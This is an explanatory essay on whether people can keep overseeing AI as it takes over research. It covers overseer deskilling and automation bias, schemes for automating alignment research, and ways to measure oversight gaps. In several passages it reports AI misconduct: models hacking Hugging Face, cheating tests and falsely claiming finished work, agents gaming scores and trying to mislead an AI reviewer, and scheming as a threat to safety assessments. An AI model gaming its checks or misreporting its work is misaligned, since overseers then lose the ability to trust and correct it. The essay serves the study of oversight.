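2. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score.
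3. The third is how much the score rises as algorithms become more efficient, which they put at about 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The second quantity therefore has to exceed

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

In other words, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff now report a fourfold gain. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required their productivity to rise more than ninefold.

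Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which makes their conclusion safer. Other inputs could reverse it. They also list an estimate by Ho that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1,

and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimated 9. The 9 per cent is also an average over a year and a half in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the current figure is probably higher. The calculation gives some reason to think that early leads don't yet grow by themselves, but it can't rule out that they soon will.

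Shortages of computing power or data, or diminishing returns, could still interrupt such an acceleration. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, which would reduce the commercial reward for winning the race.

Failures provide a more immediate reason to keep people involved. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports, so at least part of the cost fell on the company itself. In the 100-day project, replacing human review with AI review saved 18 days when AI was ten times as fast. If a serious failure stopped work for 90 days, the switch would still pay unless it raised the chance of such a failure by more than

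18 / 90 = 20

percentage points per project. A cautious developer might add the cost of lost customers and new regulation, which would lower that figure considerably. But a developer pays only for failures that somebody discovers. If a flaw passes unnoticed into later models, the faster laboratory will look like the better-run one until the flaw causes damage.

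## Do people lose the ability to oversee as AI does more of the work?

A laboratory can keep all its reviewers and still lose much of its ability to oversee AI if the reviewers gradually forget how to do the work they are checking.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can weaken people's ability to oversee it. When a machine takes over routine work, the operator's job becomes watching it and stepping in when it fails. These failures tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets the daily practice that used to prepare her for them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) sum up the argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer" and apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

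*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people hand more work to more capable systems. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting them, and may become less able to notice what a contract deliberately leaves out. The article also claims that many overseers could no longer do the job without AI, but gives no evidence of how many.

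Weaker oversight doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 pieces of AI work a year and 1 per cent contain a serious fault. She meets 20 faults, catches 80 per cent of them and misses four. A better system then makes a tenth as many mistakes, so she meets only two a year. If lack of practice halves her detection rate to 40 per cent, she misses

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

faults a year. She has become a much worse overseer, but fewer faults get through. The result is different if the company also produces ten times as much work and hires ten times as many reviewers. Each of them still meets only two faults a year, and together they miss 12. The remaining faults may also be more serious than the ones the better system no longer makes.

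### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias can make skilled people miss errors they could easily have found. In classic flight-simulator studies that the World Economic Forum describes, professional pilots failed to act on problems the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. They made errors about 55 per cent of the time in scenarios where the information they needed was available.

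Feeling accountable may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a company can't make people feel accountable just by putting their names on an approval form. In a 1998 cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly improve their performance. The pilots who checked more were those who already felt accountable.

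Programmers make similar mistakes with coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent to help. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent faults and felt highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault.

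Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Several deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is often sensible. A lapse of attention is also easier to repair than a lost skill, because a visible failure can make someone attentive again within minutes but can't restore a skill she has forgotten.

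### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and a web search.

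Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without using AI. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect was about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a random participant who worked without AI would outscore a random one who used it about 70 per cent of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

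The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that matters most for overseeing AI-written code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical AI user ran into one. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

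How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
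| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. The people who asked for explanations may have already been more interested in learning.

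The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and had no need to use Trio afterwards. They might have learned more if their jobs had required Trio. But they used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

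### Do experienced people lose skills they already have?

The clearest evidence that people can lose skills they already have comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and about 22 per cent afterwards.

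If the patients were similar, doctors working without the tool missed about a fifth of the cases they would have found before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because many examinations now had AI help.

Researchers at AI companies describe losing touch with their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an employee in Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement who realises on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In a personal statement on AI risk, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. He barely looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but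 to have a second copy of Astra read what the first produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

These are three people's impressions, and none of them measured a skill. Someone who has stopped reading code may still be able to read it, and roon could as easily have been describing a lack of time as a loss of ability. But the speakers have seen the change firsthand, and it isn't flattering to them or their employers.

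Even if experienced researchers keep their skills, a laboratory will eventually need to replace them. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports on 13 junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues for questions about how to implement something. The juniors still asked their seniors about business rules and architecture, so they may have got more advice on judgement and less on detail. Some had rules to protect their learning, such as never using a function they didn't understand.

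AI can also help people learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach, and some described learning new skills. These accounts are self-reported, and people who complete an unfamiliar task with AI may overestimate how much they have learned. It is still plausible that some developers become able to review a wider range of work, even as they get worse at the details of any one part.

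A theoretical model by Acemoglu (2026) suggests how choices that make sense for each person could erode general knowledge that everybody uses. AI advice on a particular problem saves people effort, but that effort would also have helped maintain the general knowledge. In the model, if people readily cut back their effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, although everyone still receives good personal advice. Beyond some point, more accurate AI leaves people worse off. The model shows that such a collapse is possible under its assumptions, but not that it is likely.

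### What can approval records reveal?

A company might look for signs of declining oversight in its own records. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how their staff work with agents, and OpenAI's include how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. None of these figures measures what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention figures the closest published measure, but a person may intervene because she found a flaw by reading the code or only because the program crashed. Neither company has set a level at which its figures would trigger limits.

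Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose 4 per cent of an agent's requests are harmful. A careful person who rejects three quarters of those and approves everything else has an approval rate of 97 per cent, while someone who never reads a request has a rate of 100 per cent. If the agent improves until only 0.4 per cent of its requests are harmful, the rates are 99.7 and 100 per cent, and the two people become very hard to tell apart.

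Response times add a little information about whether someone reviewed the work. A person who approves a 300-line change in two seconds plainly hasn't reviewed it, but one who takes ten minutes may have been away from their desk. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people can exchange many messages with an agent without thinking about its work. A company would learn more by planting harmful requests and counting how many of them people reject.

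Approval records will also cover less of the work as people approve fewer actions. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a list of steps by which organisations adopt AI. He placed Anthropic on the third step, where people manage agents by exception. He said the company was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude itself starts most of the agents.

### How much does an overseer need to understand?

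Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below this level of understanding, a person can still approve and reject AI work, but her oversight is empty. To be above it, she must be able to do three things:

1. She can verify an output, for example by finding a contradiction that fluent writing hides.
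2. She can reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, without an AI summary.
3. She can recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop the work or ask for help.

Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100 for each of three abilities. Someone who scores 90, 90 and 20 fails, even though their average is about 67.

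The threshold is lower than the World Economic Forum article's standard, which is that the overseer could still do the job without AI. Lin and colleagues don't expect a software developer to remember a language's exact syntax, for example, but she must be able to reason about how the program could fail. Falling below the threshold also differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave at a given moment. A developer who checks everything carefully today could still fall below the threshold after years of seeing only finished work.

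Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly. While work is routine, AI makes up for what people no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. This explains why an organisation might discover the problem suddenly, but the skills could have been fading steadily. The work is a position paper and doesn't offer data showing a sharp drop or propose a number for the threshold at which oversight collapses.

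Measuring any loss of the ability to oversee would require testing people without AI help, because overseers need this ability most when the AI system is unavailable or its answer is in doubt. Lin and colleagues suggest asking engineers to diagnose planted bugs and clinicians to review charts that contain deliberate errors.

No single pass mark for understanding can suit everybody. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that adequate understanding depends on the person, what she needs to understand and why. A company could set a mark for each role by testing its reviewers and then measuring how many planted faults each catches in ordinary work. If detection dropped sharply below a certain test score, that score would be a real threshold. If it fell gradually instead, the company would have to set the mark by deciding how much risk to accept.

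Individual results would also be noisy. Suppose a company plants ten faults and requires a reviewer to find at least seven. Someone who normally finds 80 per cent of faults would fail about 12 per cent of the time, and someone who normally finds only half would pass about 17 per cent of the time. Planting more faults would make the test more reliable, but it would take longer. The test can include only the kinds of fault that its designers have thought of.

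People may also cheat. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, about 25 per cent still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

The threshold is probably measurable for a defined role and known types of fault, but not as a general property of a person. Where people can't reach it, Lin and colleagues recommend changing the system, narrowing the overseer's role or giving the job to someone more capable. If none of this happens, they would hold the role's designers responsible for failures, not the overseer.

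### Why compilers and aircraft are different

People already rely on machines whose work they could not do themselves. Most programmers never read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and few could write it. Airline pilots fly safely without being able to build an engine. If this kind of ignorance is harmless, losing the ability to write software might be harmless too.

A compiler follows the published rules of a programming language, so each instruction has a defined meaning. When the compiler breaks a rule, someone can demonstrate the error. Many programmers use the same version and report its faults. The programmer also still understands her own program, in which she specifies exactly what she wants.

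A request to a coding agent is much less exact than code in a high-level programming language. "Make the login page faster" doesn't specify whether the agent may remove a slow security check. The engineer has to examine the result to find out how the agent interpreted her request, and she still needs some of her old programming skill to do that. Chan and colleagues' comparison with high-level languages therefore works only when the request leaves little room for interpretation.

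Aviation is a closer comparison because a pilot supervises the autopilot and may have to take over. The World Economic Forum notes that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot to maintain their skills. But the pilots in the simulator studies still missed errors they could have caught, so licences and practice reduce the problem without removing it.

Regulators also certify the knowledge of people who operate nuclear reactors or manufacture medicines. Bodkin and colleagues point out that reactors and drug manufacturing are engineered systems based on well-understood theory. An AI model's behaviour instead emerges from training, and its developers can't yet work it out by reading the model's parameters. An examiner can therefore test whether an engineer understands how the company trained a model, but nobody can yet fully explain why the model behaves as it does.

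AI systems also change faster than a compiler or an aircraft type, which can build up a track record over many years. Gaube and colleagues list short development cycles and shifts in performance over time among the reasons AI is harder to oversee than earlier automation. Even if a system completes 3,000 tasks without a serious fault, much of that evidence no longer applies when the developer replaces the model a few months later.

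The comparison works best for narrow tasks with exact requirements. If an unchanged AI system converts files between formats and a program checks every result, a company loses little when its staff forget how to convert them by hand. The same is true of code that comes with a formal proof, as long as somebody can still read the specification.

A pilot can also do without an engineer's knowledge because the airline can call on engineers when an engine behaves strangely. Individuals can safely lose a skill if enough others keep it and are available in time. At an AI laboratory, the experts an engineer would call on are researchers like Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

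## Can alignment research be handed to AI that people cannot check?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many alignment researchers expect to hand much of their work over to AI, partly because there are so few of them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-1, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, and by 2025 there were about six times as many, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. If AI makes the rest of AI development many times faster, a few hundred researchers will probably fall behind.

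Under the proposed solution, AI systems would work out how to make slightly more capable systems safe, and those systems would do the same for their successors. In nested oversight, each system only has to judge the next one. Under this proposal, it would also have to invent training methods, run experiments and gather evidence that its successor is safe to use. In 2023, an OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability. The team no longer exists, but Leike now leads similar work at Anthropic.

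### Judging the work or judging the worker

Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and the AI could then do much more research quickly. People might manage this smaller step even if they could never align a superintelligence by themselves.

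People who hand alignment research to AI would still have to know whether the research was any good. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it, and notes that people usually do both. A detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi believes it partly for its content and partly because an ordinary suspect could hardly have invented it. A superintelligent suspect could have, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

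Scientists also rely on knowing how a paper was produced. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get the paper right, so she looks for ordinary mistakes. She has less reason to assume this of an AI system that developers have trained to win approval, so she has to examine the paper itself more thoroughly.

How well people can judge alignment research done by AI depends on the kind of research. Some of it aims to improve something measurable, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith thinks people judge fairly well because they can keep correcting their judgments with experiments and mathematics. He is much less confident about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. An example is a strategy for controlling systems that nobody has built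 yet. Einstein's theory of relativity, though difficult, isn't conceptual in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could take a model that was not trained on some recent results in string theory and test which forms of AI assistance let physicists from other fields recover those results with the model's help.

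He is cautiously optimistic that building the first good automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that somebody has to judge from the combined experimental evidence whether the system is safe, and that this judgement is partly conceptual.

### Errors that need no ill intent

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this judgement could be catastrophically wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They call the judgement an overall safety assessment and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The alignment research succeeds if this estimate is accurate and the risk of scheming is low.

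Making the estimate involves fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some tasks of this kind are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Two of these matter most for safety assessments.

Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much these results reveal about the real system, and combine many such results even though they may all depend on the same assumptions.

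Human scientists make mistakes on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. The mistake was tolerable because later experiments exposed it. But a company that relies on an overconfident safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because training rewards work that people approve of. Suppose an AI system's first papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. Training then teaches the system to avoid all the errors they caught. Its next papers contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, of which the reviewers catch about 9. They find 82 per cent fewer errors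 and may conclude that the research has improved greatly, although the number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do because the name could reveal the test to the model being tested. Eventually, the research may depend on concepts or patterns that people cannot follow, and then careful reading won't reveal the errors.

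Current models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind, so the figures are stronger evidence that AI-written research will contain errors than that nobody will find them.

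### Ten studies with one shared flaw

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten studies then test the model for signs of scheming, and it passes them all. A safe model would pass every study, and a scheming model would pass each one 55 per cent of the time.

If the studies were independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability

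0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025,

and the chance that this model is scheming would be 0.0025 / 1.0025, or about 1 in 400.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every study. If it is right, a scheming model passes each study half the time. The pass rate for a single study is still

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

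so each study reports its own reliability correctly. But a scheming model would now pass all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that this model is scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 1 in 11. A developer who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 36.

Another hundred studies based on the same theory would barely reduce the risk, leaving it at about 9 per cent. A single study that did not depend on the theory would cut it to about 5 per cent, if a scheming model would pass that study half the time.

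Automated researchers may share more blind spots than human researchers do, because they may be copies of one model with the same training. AI overseers can have the same problem. Automated researchers can also produce so many papers that nobody can trace all the connections between them. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important studies, but would then have to trust its choice.

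Debate in its usual form doesn't solve this problem, because it breaks a claim into steps that follow from one another. A safety assessment has to combine uncertain evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no scalable oversight method that satisfactorily handles the connections within that evidence. One of their suggestions is to have AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. Developers could score the new studies by how well another AI system, seeing only those studies, predicts the conclusions of the full body of research.

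Their argument doesn't show how often such errors will occur. Carlsmith could reply that automated researchers can use questions with known answers to test how best to combine evidence. That might well help, but somebody would still have to judge whether the lessons apply to questions without known answers.

### Testing methods that AI systems invent

A developer might try to test the results of AI-written research instead of reading it. AI agents would propose training methods, and the developer would use whichever produced the best-behaved model.

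Suppose the agents propose 1,000 methods, of which ten produce an honest model. An honesty test passes all ten, along with 2 per cent of the other 990, or about 20. About two thirds of the methods that pass are then bad. If the test wrongly passed only 0.1 per cent, about one passing method in 11 would be bad. To tell which error rate applies, the developer needs to understand how a dishonest model would behave during the test, because she can't find out by running it again.

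The agents' search, the tests and the rule for picking a winner together form a safety method that people designed. People therefore need an argument that the whole method works, just as they would if they had written the training method themselves. Automation speeds up the search, but people still have to do the hardest part, which is working out what would count as evidence that a system is safe.

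The method could still be worth using, since agents can try far more ideas than people can, and the argument for a particular test may be simple. But if developers understand why their tests would expose a dishonest model, they may be able to use that understanding in a simpler method. For instance, they could train one model to search for situations in which another misbehaves, and leave less of the design to AI.

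People could also read the AI systems' own arguments for why a method is safe, but judging those arguments is itself a fuzzy task, with no clear test of success. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton describe four levels of automation. The publication Transformer places AI tools such as those that write code and audit models at the lowest level, where people devise the method and AI automates parts of it. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, agents also invented the methods.

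### Research with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a separate system, which held the correct answers and scored the predictions by performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues had used.

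Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from Anthropic, puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. In April, Clark (2026) described the result in *Import AI 454* as automated research beating humans. The agents did beat the humans on this test, but they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the two people tuned existing ones.

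The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly.

The agents also found shortcuts. In mathematics, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Neither shortcut is evidence about how a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The researchers recognised this because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

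In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods that retrained a small open model in about half an hour, and a separate system scored each result on three to five tests.

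The score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closed 60 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none on a third, its average improvement would be 40 per cent, but its score would be

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3) = 0.

An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

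The top method for each of the ten failures also improved behaviour on a test that the agents never saw. Methods selected from among the best continued to work on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised for only one test, so it was important to use several different tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero.

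Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since only the agents could learn from their failures. The agents also benefited from luck, because their result was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high.

Giving the agents researchers' ideas as starting points did not improve their results. But in the weak-to-strong study, giving each agent a different starting direction had helped considerably, so the value of human guidance may depend on the task or the model.

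Another experiment was closer to the real plan because the AI researcher was slightly less capable than the model it was training. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. The audit also covers only those ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many others.

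An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the final reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

A vaguer score can stall the research. In a separate experiment, researchers asked a team of agents to gather evidence for a blog post, which AI judges scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had decided that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. In another run, on a different task, agents reached the top score almost immediately. Since their score could not rise any further, they devised harder tests and used them to improve their method.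 The researchers considered this by far their most successful run.

In both of Anthropic's studies, agents could try hundreds of ideas without a person reading any of them because they had a score to optimise. But people had first decided which failures to measure and which tests to trust, and those decisions are the fuzzy part of the work. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no tests, which would leave agents with nothing to optimise.

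### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed, which is general machine learning, not alignment research. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

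Both rejected the result. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the ideas too quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

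The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again with a better idea.

This failure differs from the one Bowkis and colleagues fear, because the papers were plainly bad and the experts confidently said so. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. People can manage such failures by rejecting the work. It would be more dangerous if agents learned to write convincing papers before they learned to judge their own evidence.

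Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. Stronger models have since appeared and could do better.

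### What would justify trust without checking?

If people eventually can't check the research, they will have to defer to AI systems, which means accepting a system's conclusion because they trust the system. Patients defer to doctors, but other doctors can check the treatment, and patients' recoveries provide a record of how good the doctor is.

A developer could test an automated researcher on questions that people have settled but the researcher has never seen. If it made 300 such safety assessments without a serious error, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious errors on similar questions was below about 1 per cent. That may still be too high for a decision that nobody can reverse. The questions that people can't settle are also likely to be harder than the ones in the test.

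The developer would therefore need evidence that good performance on work people can check carries over to work they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, there is some reason to trust it on even harder problems. However, a scheming model could deliberately do well on the test and behave differently later, so the developer would also need a way to rule out scheming without relying on behaviour alone, such as reliable interpretability.

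A trustworthy researcher would also have to report doubts about its own work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages this, because a model that points out its own mistakes may lose reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, found that it sometimes failed to mention obvious problems but identified them as soon as they asked.

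Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI system's successor will take over the alignment research, a safety assessment of the current system must also estimate whether people will be able to check the successor's research well enough to judge the system after that.

Leike thinks deference is attainable. He considers aligning a far more capable system directly to be much harder than building a model that matches human alignment researchers and that people trust more than themselves to do the work. He also says models are becoming better aligned with each generation. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, replies that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about much more capable and independent systems.

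Researchers told the publication Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on how aligned is enough.

Carlsmith believes there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and he doesn't think it requires deferring completely to AI systems. People could watch the work as it is produced and intervene for as long as they can recognise problems. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rush the research while AI capabilities are growing explosively, so he wants developers to be able to slow down even if their automated researchers are good.

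## What could keep oversight feasible, and at what cost?

Carlsmith wants developers to be able to slow down, which is probably the most expensive way to keep human oversight feasible. A developer could start more cheaply by measuring how much its overseers miss. It could also refuse to use work that nobody on its staff understands, or to continue training a model without a convincing argument that the next step is safe. Governments could require any of these measures, although a law may ensure only that an overseer is present.

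### Measuring what overseers miss

A company can test its oversight by building a sealed-off copy of its research environment and having a model attempt sabotage there, for example by spoiling experiments, hiding weaknesses in code or manipulating test results. The company then reports the share of these attempts that its usual oversight detects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls this oversight red-teaming.

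Building a realistic copy takes a lot of work. The test measures how well the company would catch an attempt, but not how often its models make one. Reviewers who know a test is under way may pay more attention than usual.

A company can also look back at real work in an oversight retrospective. It takes a random sample of AI-generated code, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it records whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review and what defects people found. It also records how serious the defects were and whether people found them during review, before use or afterwards. If defects become more common, the oversight gap has probably widened.

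The obvious weakness is that these records include only defects that somebody eventually found. Planted faults can help to estimate the rest. Suppose reviewers find 40 serious faults in three months, and another 10 come to light after release. The reviewers seem to have caught 80 per cent. But the company had also planted 50 similar faults, and the reviewers caught only 20 of those, or 40 per cent. If the real faults were equally hard to find, the work contained about

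40 / 0.4 = 100

serious faults, and 50 of them are still undiscovered. This is a rough estimate. With only 50 planted faults, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 150, and it could be higher still if real faults are subtler than planted ones.

Other records are easier to collect but say less about whether oversight works.

| What a company could record | What an increase might mean | Main weakness |
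|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Mistakes by AI have larger consequences | Researchers may understate AI's part |
| Time that researchers spend checking AI work | People are doing more oversight | Time does not show how well they check |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | The company needs more oversight | Some attempts may go unnoticed |
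| Actions that AI systems may take without approval | People have handed over more control | A permission does not show how often AI systems use it |

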